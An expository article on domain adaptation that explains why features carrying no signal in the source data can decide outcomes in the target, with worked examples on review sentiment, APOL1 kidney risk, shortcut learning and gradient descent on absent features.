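# Features that carry no signal in the source domain but decide the answer in the target domain

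## Source data, target data and what can shift between them

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning concerned with models that are trained on one body of data and used on another. *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2011) opens with the example of a model that is trained to predict star ratings from the text of book reviews and then run on reviews of kitchen appliances. Book reviewers write "packed with fascinating info" when they are pleased and "plot is very predictable" when they are not, while kitchen reviewers write "a breeze to clean up" or "leaking on my countertop". The phrase "a breeze" goes with high ratings in the kitchen reviews but does not occur in the book reviews, so the model cannot learn from its training data how much weight to give the phrase. More book reviews will not help if book reviewers never write it.

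The same thing happens wherever vocabulary, equipment or population differs. A program that learns parts of speech from newspaper text has no examples of "opioid" to draw on when it tags medical abstracts. Kouw and Loog (2019) note in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that images from medical scanners vary with vendor and calibration, so a diagnostic system built at one hospital often does badly at the next.

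### Features, weights and risk

A feature is one input variable. In the review data, each feature records a single word or a pair of adjacent words, and Blitzer and colleagues had roughly 100,000 of them. The label is what the model has to predict, here the number of stars. A feature carries signal in a domain if knowing its value improves predictions of the label there, either alone or once the other features are known.

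A linear model multiplies each feature by a number called its weight and adds up the results. A toy model might start from 3 stars, add 1 if the review contains "excellent", subtract 1 if it contains "predictable", and add w if it contains "a breeze". No book review contains "a breeze", so the model makes the same predictions about books whether w is 0, 1 or −2. For the kitchen review "Excellent, a breeze to clean", those three values of w give predictions of 4, 5 and 2 stars.

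A linear classifier chooses between classes by checking which side of a threshold the same weighted sum falls on. In *Co-Training for Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Weinberger and Blitzer sort the reviews into two classes, counting anything above 3 stars as positive. Their classifier is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With two features, one can draw the classifier as a straight line with one class on each side.

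The loss measures how bad a single prediction is. For star ratings, a common choice is the squared error. If the kitchen reviewer above gave 5 stars, the three versions of the toy model have losses of 1, 0 and 9. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss on an example drawn from the domain. Nobody can compute it exactly, so training usually minimises the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the examples at hand. Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus that of the best possible predictor on the same domain, so it leaves out the loss that label noise makes unavoidable.

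All three versions of the toy model have the same risk on book reviews. They differ only in their risk on kitchen reviews, which the training procedure has no access to.

### The two domains and the data available from each

Kouw and Loog define a domain as a probability distribution over inputs and labels together. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model must perform. Both domains use the same list of possible features and labels, so a phrase can be on the list without ever appearing in one of the domains.

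Kouw and Loog illustrate the definition with heart patients described by two features, age and cholesterol level. The source is a hospital in Budapest, and the target is a hospital in Long Beach, California. A straight line fitted to separate sick from healthy patients in Budapest does so poorly in Long Beach because the two groups of patients differ in age.

How much anyone can do about this depends on what they hold from the target domain, and there are three situations to keep apart.

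In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data. The usual approach is to train on one or several source domains and hope that whatever works across them also works elsewhere. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) distinguishes this setting from domain adaptation by whether the developer has access to target data.

In unsupervised adaptation, the developer has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such as kitchen reviews without their star ratings. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the widely studied case. It gets this attention because inputs are usually easy to collect, while labelling them takes time. Test-time adaptation, surveyed in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), is more restrictive. The model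 starts from source training alone and updates itself on unlabelled target inputs as they arrive, without access to the source data.

In semi-supervised adaptation, a small part of the target data also has labels. Kouw and Loog use the term even if only one target example is labelled. In one study, Chen and colleagues used 2,000 labelled source reviews and varied the number of labelled target reviews from 0 to 1,600.

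What a developer can learn about "a breeze" depends heavily on the target data available. With no target data, the developer may not know that the phrase matters, or even that kitchen reviewers use it. Unlabelled reviews show that they use it and which words appear around it. A few labelled reviews show what ratings go with it.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

Here x is the full input, y is the label and p denotes probability. The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored in two ways. It equals p(x), how often each input occurs, times p(y | x), the probability of each label given that input. It also equals p(y), how common each label is, times p(x | y), how often each input occurs among examples with that label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes between source and target.

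Under **covariate shift**, the inputs follow different distributions in the two domains, but p(y | x) stays the same. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving system that is trained in clear weather and then used in fog or snow. The weather changes how road scenes look, but not what counts as a pedestrian.

Under **concept shift**, p(y | x) differs between the source and target domains. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where people in different regions use different names for the same drink.

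Under **label shift**, the frequencies of the labels change while p(x | y) stays fixed. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes an infectious disease that prevention makes rarer, but whose patients show the same symptoms as before.

These categories can overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of infected people and 10% of everyone else. If 10% of the population is infected, a person with the symptom has a 50% chance of being infected. If only 1% is infected, the chance drops to about 8%. The symptom is as common within each group as before, but p(y | x) has changed. A label shift therefore usually changes p(y | x), the quantity that defines concept shift. An exception is when the input fully determines the label. Dive into Deep Learning notes that covariate shift and label shift can then hold at the same time.

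The field also has no agreed terminology, as Lemberger and Panico (2020) warn in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. They call label shift "prior shift". Maharana and colleagues reserve "concept shift" for cases where p(x) stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, drop that condition and also count new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The broad sense without new classes is the useful one here, so concept shift will mean any difference between the domains in the probability of a label given the input.

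### Support and overlap

The change in "a breeze" can naturally be seen as covariate shift. On this view, the phrase would have been praise in a book review too, had anyone written it there, and only its frequency differs between the domains. Blitzer and colleagues take a stronger version of this view, assuming that a single set of weights gives the expected rating in both domains. Chen and colleagues, who include Blitzer and use a version of the same reviews, write instead that p(y | x) differs between source and target.

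We cannot choose between these descriptions using the source data, and the reason involves the support of a distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur. Chen and Xia define it exactly as the set of points for which every surrounding open region, however small, has positive probability. Reviews containing "a breeze" are in the support of the kitchen domain but not the book domain.

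The source distribution doesn't determine the probability of each rating for a book review containing "a breeze", because no such review occurs in it. Any answer fits it equally well. Chen and Xia prove more generally that if the target puts probability on inputs outside the source's support, the average of the source's label probabilities over the target's inputs is arbitrary. The usual measure of concept shift relies on such an average, so it has no definite value in these cases. They replace it with a comparison between each target input and nearby source inputs, which they choose by optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into the other while moving probability as little as possible. The new measure can be computed, but it depends on how one measures the distance between inputs.

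Support is a yes-or-no condition, and in practice it is too weak. If one book reviewer in a million writes "a breeze", the phrase is in the support, but the training data are nearly useless for learning about it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, describe a stronger condition, overlap, which holds when every input that can occur in the target has a source density of at least some fixed ε > 0. The smaller ε has to be, the less information the source provides about the rarest of those inputs. They also note that overlap becomes less likely as the number of features grows, which is a concern for a problem with 100,000 of them.

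The condition applies to whole inputs, so checking features one at a time can mislead. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two features, each ranging from −1 to 1. The source data fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and the target data fill the other two. The label is 1 whenever the second feature is positive. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so nothing seems to have shifted. But in the source, the second feature is positive exactly when the first is negative. A rule that uses only the first feature, predicting 1 when it is negative, is therefore always right in the source and always wrong in the target.

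### Variance, covariance and principal directions

A feature can fail to vary in the source, or vary only in step with another, as in the quarter-squares. Variance and covariance describe these cases. The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive if the features tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Zero covariance rules out a linear trend between the features, but they may still depend on each other in a curved way.

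We can again plot the heart patients as dots, with age on the horizontal axis and cholesterol on the vertical axis. We rescale both features to mean 0 and variance 1, and assume a covariance of 0.8, which is an invented figure. The dots then form a long, tilted cloud, from young patients with low cholesterol at the lower left to old patients with high cholesterol at the upper right. The variance is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 along that diagonal and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the perpendicular direction, where one feature rises as the other falls.

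A direction here is a single feature or a weighted combination of features along which the data may vary. The two diagonals are the principal directions of the cloud. The leading one has the greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to those before it. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a square table of the features' variances and covariances. The matrix stretches each eigenvector without turning it, and the amount of stretch, the eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows that no other direction has more variance than the leading one, because the variance along any direction is a weighted sum of the eigenvalues, with weights that depend on how closely the direction lines up with each eigenvector. Age alone lies halfway between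 the diagonals, so its variance is half of 1.8 plus half of 0.2, which is again 1.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) draws the cloud as an ellipse that reaches two standard deviations (square roots of the variance) along each principal direction. For the patients, the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide. With more features, the same method gives an ellipsoid in more dimensions.

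Computing the principal directions of a target domain requires only unlabelled data, so a large variance does not prove that a direction has anything to do with the label. The directions also depend on the units of measurement. For example, measuring age in months instead of years, while leaving cholesterol's units unchanged, turns the leading direction towards age.

If age and cholesterol rose together in perfect proportion in the source, the ellipse would flatten into a line, with variance 2 along it and 0 across it. A model could then put all its weight on age, put it all on cholesterol, or split it evenly without changing its predictions for the source patients. Blitzer and colleagues state the general rule that weights can be estimated from source data only in directions in which the source inputs vary. "A breeze" is the extreme case, since it has no variance at all among book reviews.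 A missing direction is one that predicts the label in the target domain but that the source-trained model ignores or cannot estimate.

### What domain adaptation sets out to do

The aim is to build a model with low risk on the target domain from labelled source data and whatever data the target supplies. This is impossible without some assumption about how the domains are related. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a world where the pictures stay the same but every cat is called a "dog" and every dog a "cat". Unlabelled pictures from that world cannot reveal the swap. Every method therefore adds an assumption, and Kouw and Loog conclude that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

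Those assumptions are weakest for missing directions, because the source labels contain nothing to correct or reweight there. Blitzer and colleagues point to published systems that use such features without target labels and get good results, though they concede that this may look impossible. The systems rely on the familiar words that appear alongside the new ones. This raises the question of what can be learned about a feature whose effect never appeared in the labelled data, and what assumptions that requires.

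## The different ways a feature can carry no signal in the source

The phrase "a breeze" carries no signal in the book reviews because no reviewer uses it. But a feature can also appear throughout the source and still carry no signal. Why it carries no signal affects how much we can learn about it from the source labels. To compare the reasons, we need an exact measure of signal.

### Measuring signal

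The mutual information between a feature X and a label Y measures how far the two are from being independent. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the formula

I(X; Y) = E[log(p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)))],

where E is the average over examples drawn from the domain. If feature and label are independent, the fraction always equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a feature that always reveals the outcome of a fair coin flip carries 1 bit about it.

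Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), takes the same average among examples that share values of the other features Z, then averages the results over those values. It measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known.

Either quantity can be zero while the other is not. In each row below, x1 is a fair coin flip.

| How the data arise | Bits x2 carries about y alone | Bits x2 adds to x1 |
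|---|---|---|
| x2 is a copy of x1, and y = x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 is a separate coin flip, and y = 1 when x1 and x2 differ | 0 | 1 |
| x2 is a separate coin flip, and y = x1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, x2 alone predicts the label no better than guessing, but the two features together determine it. Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, calls a feature like x2 contextual, a feature that helps by itself primary, and a feature that never helps irrelevant. In Turney's example of a program that recognises spoken vowels, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

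Both quantities depend on the domain. If every recording in a domain comes from speakers with the same accent, accent carries zero bits there, whether or not the sound spectrum is also known. In each of the five cases below, the feature adds no or almost no information to the other features in the source, but a good deal in the target.

### Absent or constant in the source

Two variants of the gene APOL1, G1 and G2, for example, raise the risk of chronic kidney disease. According to *Phenome-wide analysis reveals epistatic associations between APOL1 variants and chronic kidney disease*, they make up about 21% and 13% of the gene's copies in African Americans, and are absent or very rare in populations without African ancestry. *Medical records-based chronic kidney disease phenotype* describes a search of the genome for variants linked to the disease, using the same definition of the disease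 for everyone. The search found a signal at APOL1 among 2,731 African Americans, and at a different gene, UMOD, among 25,377 participants of European ancestry. The European sample was nine times as large, but that was little help in detecting the effect of APOL1 variants that almost nobody of European ancestry carries.

*Genome-Wide Polygenic Risk Score for CKD in Individuals with APOL1 High-Risk Genotypes* (Vy, Coca and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which combining the APOL1 genotype with a polygenic score improved predictions of kidney disease across ancestries. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many common variants.

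If a feature never appears in the source, the source labels don't determine its weight, as with "a breeze". If the feature is always 1, source predictions depend only on the sum of its weight and the model's starting value, so one can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing those predictions.

A column that the source does not record is a different problem, because the missing feature can still vary among source patients and affect their labels. For example, the target hospital may record a laboratory test that the source hospital leaves out. Zheng, Huang and Zhao (2026) study this situation in *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* and note that health records from different centres often contain different clinical variables. Suppose a risk score rises by 1 for each unit of blood pressure and by 1 for each unit of the test, and that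 in the source the test rises by half a unit, on average, for each unit of blood pressure. A model with only blood pressure then learns a weight of 1.5, which includes the part of the test's effect that is associated with blood pressure. Keeping that weight and adding the test at the target hospital with its correct weight of 1 would count that part twice.

The source labels therefore cannot determine the test's weight or how much of the other features' weights is due to the test. Zheng and colleagues point out that even the covariance between the test and the recorded features cannot be estimated from that source alone. Estimators for missing columns need other data or assumptions.

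Columns can also be missing from the target. Zhao and Wang (*Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates*, 2026) use the example of NHANES, a US health survey that lacks polygenic scores, and the UK Biobank, which has them. To link the two, they assume that people with the same outcome and the same recorded variables have the same distribution of scores in both. They stress that this assumption does not follow from the survey having left out the scores by design.

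### Nearly constant in the source

Now suppose that 1 book review in 1,000 contains "a breeze", so a training set of 2,000 reviews has about two of them. For a feature unrelated to the others, the standard error of its estimated weight is roughly σ/√(nv), where σ is the spread in ratings that the features do not explain, n is the number of reviews and v is the feature's variance. If σ is 1 star, the standard error is about 0.7 stars for "a breeze" and 0.04 stars for a word that appears in half the reviews. The mutual information between "a breeze" and the rating is also tiny, at most 0.011 bits, even if the phrase decides the rating whenever it occurs.

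Here the source labels do determine the weight, but imprecisely. More source data reduces the error, though halving it takes four times as many reviews.

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) used US census data to compare training sets where a group is missing with ones where it is scarce. The task was to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right for 66% of the general population, and collecting data on all ages raised this to 73%. In a second experiment, the training data had too many young people but included some older ones. Giving more weight to the examples that resembled the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

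### Redundant in the source

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on a cow in a desert. If every cow in the source stands on grass and no other animal does, the animal's shape and the grass carry the same information about whether it is a cow. Shape then has plenty of signal on its own but adds nothing to grass, which is the case in the first row of the table.

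When two features always vary together in the source, as when age and cholesterol rise in perfect proportion, the source labels don't determine how to divide the effect between them. Training tends to favour one of them, possibly the wrong one. Deliberate feature selection has the same problem. Turney discusses a definition by John, Kohavi and Pfleger, under which a feature is strongly relevant only if it adds information to all the others combined. Neither of two identical features meets this definition, although removing both would hurt performance. A developer who drops the animal's shape and keeps the grass loses no accuracy in the source.

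Two features are rarely exact duplicates of each other. If shape and grass disagree in 1% of the photographs, only those photographs help tell their effects apart.

### Inactive in the source

Some features matter only under certain conditions. On dry roads, tyre tread depth has little effect on how quickly a car stops, but in heavy rain it can decide whether the car stops in time. A model trained on data from a dry region may therefore make no use of tread depth, even if the data include tyres of every depth. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) uses the term context-specific independence for variables that are independent only when certain other variables take particular values.

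An example with three binary variables shows the consequences. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips. The label equals x1 when x3 = 0 and x2 when x3 = 1. x3 is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target.

| x1 | x2 | Label in the source | Label in the target | Source rule "answer x1" in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong |
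| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |

The rule "answer x1" has an error of 0% in the source and 50% in the target, which is no better than guessing. In the source, x1 carries 1 bit about the label and x2 carries none, even given x1. In the target, the reverse is true. If x3 had been 1 in half of the source examples, x2 would have carried about 0.19 bits alone and 0.5 bits given x1 and x3, so training could have found that signal.

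A rule for this problem assigns an answer to each of eight possible inputs. The source labels determine the answers for the four inputs with x3 = 0, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 rules that make no mistakes in the source. These range from one that is right on every target example to one that is wrong on all of them. More source examples would only repeat the same four inputs, so they cannot rule out any of the 16.

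APOL1 also comes close to this pattern, because a single risk variant does little harm. *Molecular Mechanisms of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease* reports that the added risk is mainly in people who inherit two, one from each parent. If 1% of a population's APOL1 copies carried a risk variant and copies paired at random, about 2% of people would have one variant and only 1 in 10,000 would have two. Researchers could study many carriers in that population and reasonably conclude that the variant is harmless. Among African Americans, however, 13–15% have two. *The APOL1 p.N264K variant is co-inherited with the G2 kidney disease risk* reports that people with two have 7 to 30 times the usual risk of several severe kidney diseases.

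A variant's effect may also depend on a second gene. *Protein-truncating variant in APOL3 increases chronic kidney disease risk* reports that a variant of APOL3 raises the risk in combination with APOL1 risk variants. This combined effect cannot appear in a population without the APOL1 risk variants, however many people carry the APOL3 variant.

### Irrelevant in the source because the relation changes

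Reddy and colleagues use the example of predicting which households receive food stamps when eligibility rules differ between US states. Suppose one state ignores savings and its neighbour turns away households with savings above a set limit. Savings vary widely among households in the first state, but a model that includes income and household size will, with enough data, correctly give savings a weight of zero there, and that weight will be wrong in the neighbouring state.

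The source labels determine the feature's effect in the source, but not whether that effect is the same elsewhere. More source data gives a more precise estimate of the source effect, which is the wrong quantity for the target.

The relation between a feature and the answer can also change without anyone changing a rule. In one of Ying and colleagues' settings, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the source has no pictures of waterbirds on water. Every bird on water in the source is therefore a landbird, and its shape adds no information beyond the background. The target includes waterbirds on water, so shape decides the answer for those pictures. Ying and colleagues assume that each kind of bird looks the same in both domains against a given background. The probability of "waterbird" given the picture still changes, because the target contains a group that was missing from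 the source.

### How the recorded variables decide the type of shift

In the three-variable example, whether the change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on whether the data include x3. If they do, the probability of each label given the full input is the same in both domains, and only the distribution of x3 differs. This is covariate shift, with no overlap between the domains. If the data omit x3, an example with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 always has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. This looks like concept shift, and it can't be detected from the inputs alone because x1 and x2 have the same distribution in both domains.

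More generally, if c is an unrecorded variable, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The first factor may be the same everywhere, but p(y | x) still changes if p(c | x) does. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) describes a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity, trained on the general population and used on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. As an invented illustration, let 10% of obese non-smokers and 30% of obese smokers have heart disease. If 20% of obese people in the general population smoke, the model learns a risk of 14% for obese people, while the risk at the centre is 30%. Recording smoking would remove the discrepancy, provided that nothing else relevant had changed.

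Reddy and colleagues show that if an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once.

Cai and colleagues created such a case on purpose. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia but left people's level of education out of its inputs. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. A new model trained on West Virginia data that included education was right 70% of the time in Maryland.

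Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found a naturally occurring case. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and tested it in Puerto Rico, where accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower. The dataset had no column for English proficiency, so they added one from the original census survey. This shrank the gap to 2.1 points but raised accuracy in California only from 81.4% to 81.5%. English proficiency added almost nothing to predictions in the source, but a model could still learn its effect from the source labels, because Californians differ in how well they speak English. Adding the column did not significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota.

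Such changes in p(y | x) seem to be common in tabular data. Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Using a method from Cai and colleagues that compares a model's losses in the two domains on the kinds of input found in both, they attributed more than half of the drop to changes in p(y | x) in 87% of the pairs. They suspect that missing features cause these changes, and the Puerto Rico experiment supports this for one pair. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study with eight datasets, again found these changes to be the most common kind of shift. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), images are different because people label them consistently and most shifts are in the inputs.

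Adding columns does not always help. A developer can turn any concept shift into covariate shift by adding a column that identifies the domain. For example, food stamp eligibility is the same function of household and state in both datasets. But the state column has a single value throughout the source, so the source labels provide no more information about its effect than about the effect of x3.

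The same limit applies to gaps in medical records. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that when values go missing at different rates in the two domains, adding indicators of which values are missing turns the problem into covariate shift, provided the gaps occur independently of the other features or depend only on features that are always present. If the source hospital never records a laboratory test, the test's indicator is constant there, and the source data contain no results from which a model could learn what they mean.

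## Why training leaves the feature unused, and what that costs

In the three-variable example, 16 rules made no mistakes on the source data, but a training run returns only one. Which one it returns depends on the initial weights, how training updates them and whether it penalises large ones. The usual choices produce a model that makes little or no use of a feature that is absent from the source. The outcome is harder to predict for a redundant feature, and the experiments on it do not all agree.

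### The gradient on an absent feature is zero

Most large models learn by gradient descent. The gradient on a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Each training step moves the weight in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the gradient. For a linear model that predicts ŷ = w1x1 + w2x2, with half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on w2 from a single example is

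(ŷ − y) × x2.

The gradient for w2 is the error ŷ − y times x2, so it is 0 when x2 is 0. If x2 is 0 in every source example, no training step changes w2. This is true for any loss because, by the chain rule, the gradient always has x2 as a factor. In a neural network, the gradient of every weight that connects x2 to the first layer has the same factor, so adding layers does not help.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows this in 30 small networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs. Each network was trained for 5,000 more steps on every output but one. When the input matching the omitted output was held at zero, the weights leading from it kept a length of exactly 0.2000. When that input was allowed to vary, the length fell to 0.0025, even though the matching output was still omitted from training.

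An absent feature therefore keeps its initial weight. This is usually a small random number, so the feature has a small random effect on predictions in the target domain. Weight decay removes this effect by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The gradient counteracts the decay for the other weights, but the gradient for w2 is zero. With a factor of 0.99, w2 would fall from 0.2 to about 0.001 in 500 steps.

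A feature that always equals 1 in the source, unlike one that always equals 0, gets the same gradient as the model's constant term. Its weight therefore rises and falls with that term and accounts for part of the average label. Many developers subtract each feature's source mean before training, which turns a constant feature into an always-zero one.

### The smallest weights that fit

For a linear model with squared error, we can also find the weights directly. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A nonzero w2 increases the penalty without reducing the source error, so ridge regression sets w2 to zero.

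As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among the solutions that best fit the source data. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the same solution. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes both routes for a model trained on pooled source and target data. Gradient descent reaches this solution because each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If every input has x2 = 0, no step changes the weight on x2, so it stays at zero. The same is true of any direction in which the training inputs have no component, even if that direction combines several features.

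It also shows that when x2 is an exact copy of x1, a linear model splits the effect evenly between them, because both weights get the same gradient. Suppose instead that x2 is always twice x1 and that the label equals x1. Any weights with w1 + 2w2 = 1 fit perfectly, and the smallest are w1 = 0.2 and w2 = 0.4. The second feature then supplies 80% of every prediction. If it were ten times x1, it would supply 99%, so a change of units can determine which feature the model depends on.

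### Why networks often settle on the simpler feature

Neural networks can rely even more unevenly on redundant features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A single threshold is enough if one class has negative values and the other positive ones, but the boundary needs two if one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. They proved that training a network with one hidden layer on data with one feature of each kind, plus pure noise, hardly moves the weights on the two-threshold feature from their starting values, although that feature alone predicts every label.

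They also built images by stacking a handwritten digit and a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these, and shuffling the photographs among the images did not change the networks' answers. The photographs were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks without the digits.

In some of these tests, the networks used the simple feature even though it was less predictive than the complex ones. On artificial data where the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, the networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. With that feature removed, the same kinds of network reached 100%.

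Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues offer an explanation in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). With the logistic loss, each example's gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the model's score in favour of the correct class. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. Once a quickly learned feature has raised m to 5, the example has about 1/75 of its initial influence on the other weights. For two features, and approximating the network's output as linear in its parameters, they proved that the stronger the dominant feature is, the more weakly the trained network responds to the other.

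They demonstrated this with two classes of points in the plane. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units stopped using the vertical axis. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. Penalising the network's outputs instead of its weights did, because it kept m from growing so large. But the new penalty does not help with an absent feature, since its gradient also contains the factor x2.

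*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result without the linear approximation. In its data, the label depends on whether two binary inputs agree, and a third input is a shortcut that matches the label except in a small fraction λ of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, learns the shortcut first. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the trained network is right on nearly all examples that fit the shortcut and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. In simulations with a larger λ, the networks eventually learned the true rule, although some of their units kept using the shortcut.

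More source data can therefore help if some of it contradicts the simpler feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate how much data a network needs by treating training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Describing the model takes L bits, and its imperfect predictions add an average of D bits per example, so with N examples the best model minimises L + N × D. If a model using a complex feature takes 500 more bits to describe than one using a simple feature, but saves 0.05 bits per example, the complex feature is worthwhile above 10,000 examples. If the two features predict the source labels equally well, the saving is zero, and the formula implies that no amount of source data will make the network switch to the complex feature.

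They tested the formula on handwritten digits, with colours and watermarks that also helped predict the label. The amounts of data at which networks switched features correlated with the predicted amounts at 0.976. Not all the switches were improvements, because with enough data, networks moved from the digit's shape, which worked everywhere, to watermarks that predicted the training labels better but were specific to the training environments.

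Other experiments suggest that simplicity is only part of the explanation. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position also revealed the answer. They then tested networks on images where the digit and pixel disagreed. Networks trained with SGD mostly answered according to the digit, while the pixel had more influence on networks trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that aims for equally large updates in all directions of a weight matrix. Simplicity alone would not predict the SGD result, because a single pixel seems simpler than a handwritten digit. The researchers attribute it to feature strength, since SGD learns stronger features first. As they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage on images without the pixel, much as changing the units altered the linear model.

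*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, alters how training proceeds on images that combine digits and photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used Shah and colleagues' images and found that the networks' top-ranked components do respond to the photographs. The network may therefore have learned something about the photographs that does not visibly affect its answers. By contrast, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on images of textures relied on a few coarse components, although the fine ones predicted the label better.

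This suggests that training often leaves one of two redundant features underused, but a developer cannot predict which one from simplicity alone. The result for absent features is much firmer because it follows from the gradient. It applies when training on the source starts from scratch or from weights that do not already use the feature, but a pretrained network may well use it already.

### A regression with two features

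How much an unused feature costs depends on how much it varies in each domain. Suppose that

y = x1 + x2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. The features are independent and have mean 0. Their variances are 1 and s in the source, and 1 and 4 in the target. The correct weights are 1 and 1 in both domains, so this is covariate shift. A model with weights w1 and w2 has a target excess risk of

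(w1 − 1)² + 4(w2 − 1)².

If s = 0, the source data determine w1 but not w2. Weight decay or the minimum-norm solution then sets w2 to zero, which makes the second term 4. With n source examples, the squared error in w1 averages about 1/n, so the total is about 4.01 for n = 100 and 4.0001 for n = 10,000.

Now let s = 0.01, so that x2 varies a little in the source. Least squares, which minimises the squared error without a penalty, estimates w2 correctly on average, but with a variance of about 1/(0.01n) = 100/n. The target excess risk is therefore about 1/n + 4 × 100/n = 401/n. On the source, squared errors in w2 are weighted by 0.01 instead of 4, so the excess risk is 1/n + 0.01 × 100/n = 2/n. With 100 examples, the excess risk of least squares is 0.02 on the source and 4.01 on the target.

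A model that leaves out x2 has the same average loss of 4.01, but for a different reason. Its weight on x2 is always 0, while the least squares weight varies across training sets, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The least squares weight is therefore negative in about one training set in six and above 2 equally often. In the other two thirds of training sets, it is closer to the correct value than 0 is, but its larger errors in the remaining third cancel that advantage.

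Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 is a compromise. At n = 100, it roughly halves the least squares estimate of w2, so the average weight is 0.5, the squared bias is 0.25, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.25. Multiplying the sum of the squared bias and variance by 4 gives 2, and the error in w1 brings the total to about 2.01. For other values of n and s, the total is about 4/(1 + ns) + 1/(1 + n).

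| Model | Source excess risk, n = 100 | Target excess risk, n = 100 | Target, n = 1,000 | Target, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, weight of x2 set to zero | 0.01 | 4.01 | 4.001 | 4.0001 |
| s = 0.01, least squares | 0.02 | 4.01 | 0.401 | 0.040 |
| s = 0.01, ridge with penalty 1 | 0.015 | 2.01 | 0.365 | 0.040 |

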